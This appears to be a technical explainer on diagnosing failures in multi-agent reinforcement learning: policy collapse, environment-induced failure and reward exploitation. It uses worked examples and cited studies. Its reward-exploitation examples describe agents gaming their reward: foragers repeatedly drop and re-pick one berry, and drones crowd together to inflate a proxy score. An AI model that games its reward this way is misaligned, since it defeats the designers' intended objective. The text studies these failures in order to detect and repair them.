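# Telling policy collapse, environment-induced failure and reward exploitation apart in multi-agent reinforcement learning

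## Learning agents, rewards and three ways to fail

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, usually computer programs, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to train teams of simulated robots, players of strategy games and controllers for drone networks. Training often goes wrong, and the engineer may see little more than a line on a chart that rises and falls, or never rises. There are three possible explanations: the agents may have lost a good way of behaving or never found one, the environment may have made success impossible, or the agents may have earned their reward in a way the designers did not intend. Fixing the wrong cause wastes computing time and can make the failure worse.

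### A single learner

*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes reinforcement learning with one agent as a loop in which the agent takes in the current state, acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The state is the whole situation of the environment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. For example, a robot in a maze observes the corridor in front of it, while the state includes every corridor. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

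An action can lead to rewards many steps later, so the algorithm maximises the return rather than any single reward. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

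Algorithms pursue a high return in two main ways. Value-based methods learn a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The policy then follows by picking the action with the highest number. Q-learning, the standard method, corrects its estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

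Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ possible there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the agent receives a reward of 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, and γ is 0.9. The target for the update is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.15. Because the target depends partly on another estimate, errors can compound. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of numbers with a neural network. It trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps, and occasionally tries a random action to keep exploring.

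Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. The agent acts for a while, then the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average in that state (the advantage) and raises the probability of the better ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) clips the benefit that an update can gain from changing an action's probability, which discourages large changes based on one batch of data. PPO learns from experience gathered by the current policy, whereas DQN can reuse old experience, and this difference becomes important when other agents are learning in the same environment.

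### Several learners in one environment

The usual formal model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. At every step all the agents act at once, and the next state depends on the combination of their actions, called the joint action. The number of possible joint actions grows fast with the number of agents. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calculates that ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions at a single step. The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy.

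Agents can share a team reward or receive individual rewards. A team reward makes the task fully cooperative because every agent receives the same number, but that number doesn't show whose action earned it. Individual rewards give each agent more information about its own actions, but they also allow the agents' interests to diverge. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by taking an action that leaves all of them worse off if they all take it. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Murphy uses, players get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, but either player can do better than −1 by defecting on a partner who cooperates.

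Designers also decide how many networks to train. With parameter sharing, one network serves all the agents and learns from all their experience, but a bad update affects every agent at once. Bista considers sharing efficient for agents that are alike and risky for agents that need different roles. When all the agents drift into the same role, Bista names a sharing mismatch as one likely cause. Separate networks leave more room for specialisation, but each learns only from its own agent's experience.

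Agents in such systems rarely observe everything. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard cooperative model, in which the team earns one reward but each agent acts on its own history of actions and observations. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that each agent's policy is commonly given only its latest observation. Amato warns that such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

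Training can use more information than the agents will have when they act. PPO, for instance, trains a second network to estimate returns, which the agents do not need after training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), MAPPO is the version whose second network receives information about the global state, and IPPO (independent PPO) is the version whose networks both receive only local input.

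The deepest difference from the single-agent case is non-stationarity. Each agent's surroundings include the other agents, and the others are learning too. For two agents, the probability of the next state as the first agent experiences it is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s)

where the sum runs over the second agent's actions a₂, and π₂ is the second agent's policy. The rules of the environment, P, may never change. P₁ changes whenever π₂ does.

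Suppose an eastern patch holds 10 berries, which two foragers split if both go there, and a western patch always yields 7. While the second forager goes east 20% of the time, the first can expect 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 berries from going east, so east is better. If the second forager later learns to go east 80% of the time, the expected yield drops to 6 and west becomes better, although the patches themselves have not changed. A DQN agent whose replay buffer still holds steps from the earlier period keeps learning from them that east yields 9. Independent learning, the simplest approach, ignores this problem. Each agent runs DQN or PPO and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

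### What the algorithm maximises and what the designers want

The training reward is the number the learning algorithm maximises. The intended objective is the outcome the designers want. They write the reward to stand in for the objective, usually because the objective is vague, slow to measure, or too rare an event to learn from. The update rules do not refer to the objective, so the algorithm cannot detect any gap between the two.

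Bista illustrates the gap with invented figures. Three drones provide wireless coverage, and the designers care about service quality minus the interference the drones cause one another. If the drones take different roles, service quality is 26 and interference is 3.5, for a net score of 22.5. If they all crowd around the busiest spot, service quality rises to 29 and interference to 14, so the net score falls to 15. If the designers had rewarded service quality alone, training would have favoured crowding, and the reward curve would have looked excellent despite the lower net score.

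Designers can guard against this by measuring the intended objective separately, using a held-out metric that is never part of the reward. In the drone case, the metric could be the net score or the share of users with no coverage. A held-out metric is only as good as its fit to what the designers want, and some objectives cannot be measured at all.

### Three working definitions

The definitions used from here on compare three quantities, each taken in the environment as it stood when the failure occurred:

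- B, the best intended outcome that any available joint policy can reach, counted from the start of an episode (one complete run through the task)
- A, the intended outcome the trained agents actually reach
- R, the training reward they earn

The designers must also set a level of A below which they call the run a failure, and choose a reference point for "high" training reward. The natural choice is the reward that the joint policy behind B would earn.

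A failure is environment-induced when B is below the success level, so no available joint policy could have avoided it. In policy collapse, B is high enough, but A is well below B and R is below the yardstick. Better behaviour exists and would have earned more reward, but the learners lost it or never found it. In reward exploitation, A is also well below B, but R matches or exceeds the yardstick, which means the algorithm has successfully optimised the wrong quantity.

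In these definitions, "available" means available under the agents' own limits on observation, action and communication. This follows Amato, who defines the optimal joint policy as the best among decentralised ones. A task that a controller with a full view of the map could solve may therefore be impossible for agents who see only two squares ahead. A network that is too small or lacks memory counts here as a fault of the learner. Because the definitions consider what is available "from the start of an episode", B stays high even if foragers strip every bush by noon and cannot eat in the evening, since they could have eaten under a more sparing joint policy.

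Social dilemmas are hard to classify under this scheme. If all agents defect, each earns less than if all had cooperated, so the scheme classifies the run as policy collapse. Yet each agent responded correctly to its own reward, and a better optimiser would not help.

B is also hard to know, because even small problems have too many joint policies to try them all. By Amato's formula, two agents with two actions and two possible observations each have 2³⁰, or about a billion, deterministic joint policies over four steps. In practice, engineers establish a lower limit for B with a feasibility witness, which is one policy, script or recorded run that succeeds under the agents' constraints. Failure to find a witness is only weak evidence that none exists.

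These are working definitions, and the literature uses "collapse" much more loosely. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, it means that a model stops exploring and settles into narrow behaviour. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses the word for a premature loss of randomness in the policy's choices and separates this from ordinary convergence, since a policy should become less random as it finds behaviour that works. *SUN* (2026) defines collapse as a latest success rate at least 50% below its earlier peak. *Zero Collapse* (2026) reserves the term for a lasting state of near-zero reward and classifies runs that never reached informative reward separately, whereas the definition above includes learners that never found a good policy. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) treats "action collapse" as something to bring about on purpose. Most of these usages describe what a run looks like,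 while the definitions here sort runs by cause, so the same run can be classified differently.

### One curve, three causes

In an invented example, ten foragers must live through a season of 100 days. Each needs one berry a day, and any that go short starve before the season ends. The designers' goal is 80% survival, but the training reward is one point for every berry a forager picks up. After some weeks of training, nine of the ten survive a typical season, and the group earns about 900 points. Then survival falls to 30% and stays there.

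In the first version, a run of bad updates has damaged the policy. The bushes bear as much fruit as before, but most foragers now walk past them, so both survival and reward have fallen. In the second version, the policy is sound, but a change in the simulator's settings has cut the harvest to three berries a day. That gives 300 berries a season, which can keep at most three foragers alive under any joint policy. In the third version, a forager can earn another point by dropping a berry and picking it up again. The foragers have learned to do this, and most of them starve after picking up the same berry hundreds of times without eating it.

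| Cause | Best reachable survival | Survival reached | Training reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy collapse | at least 90% | 30% | about 300 | Restore an earlier saved policy; train with smaller updates or more exploration |
| Environment-induced failure | 30% | 30% | about 300 | Restore the food supply or reduce the group |
| Reward exploitation | at least 90% | 30% | about 2,000 | Pay for berries eaten or days survived, then retrain |

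The survival curve is the same in all three versions, and each counts as a collapse by the criterion in *SUN* because survival has fallen by two thirds from its peak. The reward curve distinguishes the exploit from the other two, at least in an example this clear-cut. It can't distinguish the damaged policy from the failed harvest, because the group loses about 600 points in both cases. Telling those two apart requires an intervention, such as running an earlier policy in the present environment.

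A repair that works for one kind of failure may not fix another. Smaller policy updates don't fix a shortage of berries, and adding berries doesn't help foragers that have stopped eating them. Training longer on the flawed reward only makes the agents faster at picking and dropping berries. Restoring an earlier policy after an exploit improves survival for a while, but with further training the agents will probably find the loophole again because it is still in the reward.

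Causes can also overlap. Suppose the harvest had dropped to six berries a day and the policy had also deteriorated. At most 60% of the foragers could then survive, which is already below the success level, and their own behaviour would account for the further fall to 30%. Retraining alone could raise survival to at most 60%, and restoring the harvest alone would leave the damaged policy in place.

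## Policy collapse inside a single learner

A learner can lose a working policy even when the other agents follow fixed rules, the environment keeps its settings and the reward reinforces the right behaviour. Experiments with one learner make the causes easier to see because they exclude failures that arise when several agents learn together, such as the loss of cooperation between agents that share a network.

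### Lost, slow or never learned

Policy collapse, as defined above, covers both learners that lost a good policy and learners that never found one. The difference matters for the repair, because only a learner that once succeeded leaves behind a good checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from one moment in training). An engineer can conclude that a learner has lost a good policy if four conditions hold:

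- An earlier checkpoint reached the success level.
- Recent checkpoints stay below that level by more than chance would explain.
- The earlier checkpoint still succeeds in the present environment.
- The training reward has fallen along with the intended outcome.

The last two conditions guard against mistaking a changed environment or an exploit for policy collapse.

When no checkpoint reached the success level, the learner may be stuck or merely slow. *SUN*, which trains simulated robot arms on nine tasks, has a clear case of a stuck learner. Reinforcement learning from scratch had a 0% success rate on every task. With the same kind of reward and a starting policy copied from demonstrations, the average success rate was 82.03%, so the tasks were possible.

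Slow learning is harder to recognise, since a shallow curve may still rise. *Zero Collapse* trains a bidding agent in simulated auctions, partly with an actor-critic method, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates future reward. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, all three runs improved and then dropped to near-zero reward. At 10⁻⁹, the runs improved slowly and none collapsed within 500 epochs (rounds of data collection and updating). The slower runs may be stable, or may not yet have reached the point where the faster ones failed.

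Runs with the same settings can also differ by chance, because the random seed fixes each run's initial weights and random draws. At another actor-critic setting in the same experiments, one of three runs with different seeds sustained high reward, one never reached informative reward and one earned exactly zero in every epoch. Averaging the three curves would suggest mediocre learning, which none of the runs showed. Chance also affects measurements within a run. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 100 episodes has a standard error of five percentage points, so a ten-point drop between two such tests is weak evidence of decline.

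### Rules for detecting a collapse

The 50% rule from *SUN* is part of the instructions for a language model that supervises training. It counts only readings after a warm-up period:

(peak success rate − latest success rate) / peak success rate ≥ 0.5

A learner that peaked at 80% must fall to 40% or lower to count as collapsed. The supervisor is instructed not to treat smaller late dips as collapse, and to check the figures against a plot. If the drop is large enough, the supervisor makes learned corrections gain influence over the robot's starting policy more slowly.

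Other rules for identifying collapse give different results. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) deliberately disturbs learners and measures the drop from the earlier peak reward to the lowest point as a fraction of that peak. *Zero Collapse* counts a run as collapsed only if its reward peaked at 5 or more, out of a possible 25, and averaged below 1 over the last 100 epochs. The table applies all three rules to invented reward curves on that 25-point scale.

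| Peak, lowest point afterwards, final level | Drop of at least 50% at the end (*SUN*) | Peak-to-lowest ratio (*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*) | Verdict under *Zero Collapse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0.2, 0.2 | Yes | 0.99 | Collapse |
| 20, 2, 19 | No | 0.90 | Sustained high reward |
| 24, 6, 6 | Yes | 0.75 | Sustained high reward |
| 20, 11, 11 | No | 0.45 | Sustained high reward |
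| 0.5, 0, 0 | Yes | 1.00 | Never reached informative reward |

The 50% rule misses a learner that has lost 45% of its performance, as well as a deep dip from which the learner has recovered by the time of the check. A learner that never did well can also trigger the rule, because a little noise is enough to halve a tiny peak. Requiring a minimum peak would fix this last problem.

The rule also leaves out the training reward. In one of the *SUN* comparisons, further reinforcement learning cut success on a button-pushing task from 52.20% to 1.20%, while the same procedure raised success at stacking two cubes from 12.16% to 67.30%. The button-pushing result counts as policy collapse only if the training reward fell too. In the supervisor's instructions, rising reward with sharply falling success is a separate problem called "reward-proxy drift".

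### Loss of entropy

Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. For action probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p ln p

in units called nats. With four equally likely actions, H = ln 4 = 1.386 nats. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it drops to about 0.17. An agent with the second policy still tries each alternative once in 100 steps. But suppose two such agents must both depart from their habits at the same moment to discover something better. They try any given pair of alternatives together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 steps. Two agents choosing uniformly would try it once in 16.

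Low entropy also weakens the learning signal. A typical policy network outputs a score, or logit, for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. On average, a policy-gradient update changes an action's logit in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and the other three give 1. Under the uniform policy, this product is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for the better action. If the policy has already put 97% probability on one of the poorer actions and 1% on each of the others, the product is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 19 times smaller. The policy then changes slowly because it rarely samples the better action.

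The clipping in PPO can make this worse. In a common setting, the objective stops rewarding increases in an action's probability once it is 20% above its old value. This allows a rise from 0.80 to 0.96, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. *What Broke & Why* identifies this cap as the cause of entropy collapse in language-model training and recommends raising the upper limit to 28%, among other fixes. If every batch used the full allowance, an action would then need about 16 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22.

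The quantities to log are the entropy, the probability of the most likely action and the spread of rewards within a batch. The mechanism implies that entropy falls first, then the samples become alike, the spread of rewards shrinks, and progress stops because there are no longer differences in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* gives typical figures for language models, with entropy dropping from 0.4 to below 0.05 and outputs becoming identical between training steps 20 and 50. These numbers do not transfer directly to game-playing agents or robots, which have different action sets and step sizes.

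The spread of rewards can also vanish when prompts are too easy or too hard. Many language-model methods generate a group of answers to one prompt and score each against the group's average. If all the answers pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the gradient disappears. *What Broke & Why* treats this as a data problem, and its fixes include filtering out such prompts. A high average reward with no spread may even mean that the model has mastered the prompts. The catalogue also describes a later failure, in which training looks stable for about 80 steps and then collapses because the learning rate stayed at its peak while entropy was falling. The remedy is to lower the learning rate over time and stop training when entropy reaches a floor.

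### Whether falling entropy causes the failure

*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record in this report of entropy falling before reward. The researchers trained simulated attackers, which earn reward by taking over machines in a computer network. The record comes from an experiment in which the attacker learned with PPO for 50 episodes in a network of 500 machines. The researchers logged entropy and the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the two most favoured actions.

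For the first 18 episodes, entropy stayed high, the margin stayed near zero and performance improved. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy fell almost to zero and the margin rose sharply. Reward fell only afterwards. From episode 28 to the end, the attacker favoured a single action, connecting to a Git service (a store for program code). Goel and colleagues conclude that the failure began inside the policy and led to the fall in reward.

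The timing supports using entropy as a warning in this environment, but it is weaker evidence that the entropy drop caused the reward to fall. A single oversized update could have both damaged the policy and made it overconfident, with the reward falling only later. Falling entropy could also be a normal stage of learning that happened to precede an unrelated failure. The account of this experiment doesn't report the number of seeds or include a run in which the researchers kept entropy high to test whether the reward would still fall.

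The signal is ambiguous even within the study. Its list of measurements includes falling entropy as a sign of convergence, and in a separate comparison the researchers interpret strongly concentrated action scores at episode 25 as progress towards purposeful behaviour. They also describe the Git connection as a low-value action in one place and as critical to spreading through the network in another. The dominance of this action alone therefore doesn't show that the policy had deteriorated.

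Low entropy is likely to raise false alarms about collapse because successful policies also become less random. If 90 of 100 runs succeed and ten collapse, and entropy falls below 0.2 in all of them, an alarm at 0.2 would catch every collapse, but only one alarm in ten would be right. The alarm is more useful if the engineer also checks a held-out metric. Low entropy at 30% success is suspicious if a feasibility witness has reached 90%.

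To test the causal claim directly, one could continue training several copies from the episode-18 checkpoint, giving some a larger entropy bonus (a term in the training objective that favours randomness) and keeping all other settings the same. If reward held steady in most copies with the larger bonus and fell in most of the others, that would be good evidence that the loss of entropy contributed to the fall. Further copies with a lower learning rate would show whether slower updates alone have the same effect.

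*Long-MDR*, which trains language-model agents to do research, comes close to this test. When its system detects premature entropy collapse, it restores the policy and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that computes the updates) from the latest checkpoint before the collapse. It then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Because both settings change together, an engineer can't tell from a recovery which one mattered. A collapse also counts as premature only if reward is below the level it could eventually reach, which an engineer usually can't know at the time. The collapsed agents kept producing long runs of tool calls while repeating almost the same searches, so an agent can stay busy after it has stopped exploring.

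### Zero collapse

An agent can also stop learning while its choices remain as random as before. *Zero Collapse* studies auctions in which the learner faces one competitor who always bids 5. The learner wins and pays its bid if it bids more than 5, and loses and pays nothing if it bids less. Each episode has five auctions, and the learner receives the value of its wins at the end. The best bid is just above 5, so as the learner improves, its bids move closer to the point below which it loses.

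The learner draws its bids from a normal distribution with an initial mean of 10 and standard deviation of 0.5. If the mean falls to 6 and the standard deviation stays at 0.5, about 98% of bids win. At a mean of 4, about 2% win, or roughly six of the 250 bids in an epoch. At a mean of 3, the learner can expect one win in about 126 epochs. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies each action's update by the return that followed the action. If every episode in a batch returns zero, the update is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change.

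To detect this failure, the engineer should log the average bid and the share of episodes with a non-zero return. Entropy would not reveal it, because the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its spread. The mechanism implies that the average bid nears the threshold while reward is still rising, then the share of winning bids and the reward fall together, and the gradient shrinks last. A small gradient therefore confirms the collapse too late to prevent it. A low share of non-zero returns is also normal early in tasks where success is rare, so the engineer should compare the share with its earlier values in the same run.

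Smaller and more predictable updates helped prevent collapse. With plain updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, REINFORCE collapsed early in all three seeds. When the researchers capped how far the network's parameters could move in each update, it kept a high reward in every seed at every tested setting for 1,000 epochs. They changed only the update rule, so this is much better evidence that the updates caused the collapse than the timing of two curves, though it comes from three seeds per setting in one small environment.

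Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, also made learning more stable in some settings. A losing episode then counts as worse than expected and pushes the policy away from low bids. The baseline helps only while some bids still win. Once almost every episode returns zero, the estimate approaches zero too, and its remaining errors don't reliably push the policy back towards winning bids.

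### Value estimates that diverge or mislead

Capping the updates did not fully protect the actor-critic learner. Even with the cap and a smoother output function, all three seeds collapsed at the largest update size tested, probably because a critic can steer the actor in the wrong direction, and small steps in that direction still lead to collapse.

In the extreme case, the critic's estimates grow without limit. A textbook example needs only two states and one adjustable weight, w. The critic estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If training uses only steps from state 1 to state 2, each update is

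w ← w + α [ γ(2w) − w ]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every update multiplies w by 1.098. Starting from 1, the weight passes 100 after 50 updates. Each update moves the estimate toward a target that depends on the same weight, and the data never include the steps out of state 2 that would correct it. Large networks trained on old experience can enter similar feedback loops, and a later section describes pricing agents whose critic diverged.

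A value estimate above the largest possible return is an unusually clear sign of divergence. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, for example, the return can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so any estimate above 100 is wrong. An engineer should log the largest estimate and compare estimates with the returns that agents actually receive. Normally, the estimates would drift above the real returns first, then prediction errors and gradients would grow, and then behaviour would change and reward would fall. A policy may keep working for some time if the inflated estimates still rank the actions correctly.

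The opposite can also happen. *Zero Collapse* takes a checkpoint from shortly before a collapse and calculates the true values of different bids with two auctions left. After losing the current auction, the learner could still expect about 10 from the rest of the episode. After winning, it could expect about 20, minus a price of roughly 5, for a total near 15. The critic estimated the return from the rest of the episode at almost zero in both cases. Winning therefore looked about 5 worse than losing, so the critic's estimates pushed the actor below the threshold.

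Every estimate in that example was small enough to pass a check for impossible values. Only comparing the estimates with real returns for each action would have revealed the reversed ranking. The finding concerns one state in a repeat of one run, so it shows a plausible route to collapse but not how common it is.

A rising prediction error is a less reliable sign of collapse. The usual measure is the temporal-difference error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule. Goel and colleagues disabled their attacker's preferred attack method partway through a DQN run. The error rose about sevenfold, but reward dipped only briefly before the attacker switched to another method. A spike in the error can therefore mean that a healthy learner is adapting to a change in its environment.

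Errors that stay high are more worrying. The same researchers compared ordinary replay with prioritised replay, which trains more often on steps with large errors. In networks of 100 and 500 machines, prioritised replay kept errors higher for longer and ended with less reward. Because the comparison changed the replay method, it supports their view that prioritised replay caused the harm, but exactly how persistent errors led to lower reward is still an inference.

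### Loss of features and of the ability to learn

A network can also lose its ability to improve through representation collapse or plasticity loss. Its hidden layers turn observations into features, such as "food is close" or "another agent blocks the path". In representation collapse, training makes the features of different situations identical, so later layers can't choose different actions for them. Plasticity loss is a decline in the network's ability to fit new targets, which can happen even if its present policy still works.

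Inactive units are one cause of both. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If its input becomes negative for every observation, the unit outputs only zeros and receives no gradient, so its own weights stop changing. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because the targets keep changing as the policy improves, and a large update towards one target can switch off units needed for the next.

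*Zero Collapse* replaced the ReLU function in the output layer with softplus, a smooth curve whose gradient never reaches exactly zero. In matched comparisons at selected learning rates, the softplus versions sustained high reward in all three seeds, while the ReLU versions collapsed or stayed low. Changing the hidden units as well made little difference at those rates. These results suggest that keeping output units active helps, but softplus also changes how strongly an update moves the policy, and at smaller learning rates the softplus actor-critic made little progress. The benefit may therefore have come partly from gentler updates.

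An engineer can watch for these problems by running a fixed set of observations through successive checkpoints and measuring two things: the share of units that always output zero and the number of independent directions in which the features vary. To test plasticity, the engineer can copy the network, train the copy briefly on new targets and compare its progress with that of a fresh network. Inactive units and less varied features should appear first, then slower fitting, and reward may not fall until the task or the other agents change.

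A healthy network can also have less varied features, since a simple task may need only a few. *Imitate Optimal Policy* reports that "action collapse", its term for a regular internal pattern in converged policy networks, appeared clearly in a small grid world and a car-racing game but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A network with this pattern may be working well, so the engineer should test whether it can still learn before resetting any of it.

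## Collapse that arises when agents learn together

Some failures occur only when at least two agents are learning. Every network in a team may have small updates, normal entropy and accurate value estimates, and the agents may still settle on a poor joint policy. This happens because of non-stationarity: each agent's partners change as they learn, so an action that would work well with a competent partner can look bad while the partner is still acting at random.

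### Settling for a safe action

The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) used in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* to study two Q-learners with a shared reward. Agent A chooses a column and agent B chooses a row at the same time, and both receive the number in that cell. Each average is an action's mean reward when the partner chooses uniformly at random.

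| | a0 | a1 | a2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| A's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), worth 11. The agents don't need to communicate to play it, so a script that always picks a0 and b0 is a feasibility witness. But early in training, A loses 30 points whenever it plays a0 and B plays b1. Action a2 never earns less than 0 and has the highest average payoff for A, as b2 does for B. Both agents therefore drift to (a2, b2), worth 5.

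The agents then move away from (a2, b2). While A keeps choosing a2, B can earn 6 from b1 instead of 5 from b2, so B switches. A can then earn 7 from a1 instead of 6 from a2, so A switches too. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path and stayed at (a1, b1), with a reward of 7. This joint action is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own action alone. If either agent switches to its half of the best pair before the other does, the reward is -30.

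Ordinary exploration is unlikely to free them. Suppose each agent picks a random action in 10% of steps. When A tries a0, B plays b1 28 times out of 30 and b0 only once. A therefore receives −30 28 times for each time it receives 11, and its estimate for a0 settles near −27.6. That estimate is correct for B's present behaviour, and B's low estimate for b0 is equally correct for A's, so neither agent would gain by switching alone.

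Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as occurring when a poor equilibrium gives a higher average reward than a better one if the partner's action is arbitrary. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the threshold for a simpler game, in which the agents receive a reward of 3 if both choose action A and a penalty of 6 if only one does. Action A has a lower expected reward than the two alternatives until the partner chooses it at least two fifths of the time, and a partner choosing at random among the three actions does so only a third of the time. The threshold is higher in the climbing game, where agent A prefers a0 only once agent B chooses b0 more than 65% of the time, if B divides its other choices evenly between b1 and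 b2.

The size of the penalty therefore affects which equilibrium the learners reach. Claus and Boutilier showed this with a second game, in which two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and agents that aim for different 10-reward outcomes receive a penalty. When the penalty is worse than −8, the safe action has the highest average reward against a random partner. With a penalty of −100, the learners almost always settled on the safe action. They reached the reward of 10 more often as the penalty approached zero.

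Giving the learners more information does not necessarily help much. Claus and Boutilier also tried joint-action learners, which store a value for every combination of actions. Such a learner can have the correct value of 11 for (a0, b0), but it still evaluates each of its own actions by weighting the stored values by how often its partner has chosen each action. These agents performed much like independent learners. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for actor-critic methods. In the climbing game, a critic that uses both agents' actions gives each actor the same policy gradient, on average, as a critic that uses only that actor's own actions.

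A more direct remedy is optimism, which means valuing an action as though the partner will choose the best reply to it. Pure optimism did badly in the game with two good outcomes because the agents could not coordinate on one of them. When Claus and Boutilier weighted the optimistic value by the probability of a matching choice, the learners reached the optimum every time. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) tests optimism in deep learners on a repeated climbing game. The optimistic version reached the best outcome, while the ordinary version converged to a poorer one. The methods compared had average returns of 175, 175, 150 and 275. The two that averaged 175 had probably settled on (a1, b1), since 175 is to 275 as that outcome's payoff of 7 is to the best payoff of 11.

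An optimistic learner attributes bad results to its partner, so when rewards are random it can keep choosing an action that usually earns a low reward because of the environment. *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) uses a curriculum instead of optimism. It trains the agents on versions of the task with an altered reward, then transfers the learned values and stored experience to the real task. Shi and Liu found that both value-based and policy-gradient methods suffered from relative overgeneralisation, and that the curriculum overcame severe cases.

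The agents' failure in the climbing game fits the earlier definition of policy collapse, because they earn 7 when 11 is available and the better policy would also earn more training reward. Restoring an earlier checkpoint won't help, since these agents never found a good policy.

### Idle agents and missing roles

When agents share a team reward, one of them can also learn to do nothing. Suppose two warehouse robots share a reward for every box delivered. The first has learned to deliver ten boxes per episode. The second is untrained and gets in the way when it moves, which cuts the total to eight. If the second robot stands still, the total returns to ten. Its updates therefore favour standing still, even though two trained robots could deliver 18 boxes between them.

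According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the lazy-agent problem arises because one agent's exploration can disrupt a useful policy that the other has already learned. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) emphasises credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions earned the reward. In the warehouse, the reward rises as the first robot improves, and the update also credits whatever the second robot was doing. The two explanations are compatible. Crediting each agent for its own contribution, which a later section covers, addresses the second problem more directly than the first, because a robot that gets in the way while exploring does reduce the team's output.

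*Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) describes a simulated warehouse in which one agent in a team trained with independent deep Q-learning carried almost no boxes during an episode that the team completed successfully. A team whose training used an estimate of whether each agent had helped to cause the reward had no such idle agents and earned a higher team reward. The comparison of individual behaviour comes from one successful episode, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs.

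Since the team in that episode succeeded, its reward alone would not have revealed the idle agent. To detect one, an engineer can count each agent's deliveries, or replace one agent with a stationary dummy and check whether the total falls. Idleness counts as policy collapse only if a better division of labour exists. If the warehouse has one narrow aisle with room for a single robot, standing aside may be the best policy.

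In a related failure, every agent is busy but none takes a necessary role that only a minority should fill. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compare their test task to crossing a fragile bridge. The team's reward rises with the number of agents that cross, as long as at least one stays behind. If every agent crosses, the bridge collapses and the reward is zero. The best possible score is 1. The table gives the scores of a version of PPO and of QMIX, a value-based method that combines the agents' individual action values into a team value.

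| Number of agents | PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Early in training, the agents have almost no chance of discovering the limit. If 15 agents choose at random among ten actions, they all cross together about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Until then, every additional crossing raises the reward, so every agent learns to cross. Fu and colleagues then work out when it would pay one of N agents to hold back. If πⱼ is the probability that agent j crosses, holding back pays for agent i only when

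∏ πⱼ > 1/N

where the product runs over all the agents except i. With 15 agents, the others must cross with a typical probability of more than 0.824. With 50 agents, the figure is 0.923. The entropy bonus keeps the probabilities from rising that far in a large team, so no agent receives a signal to hold back.

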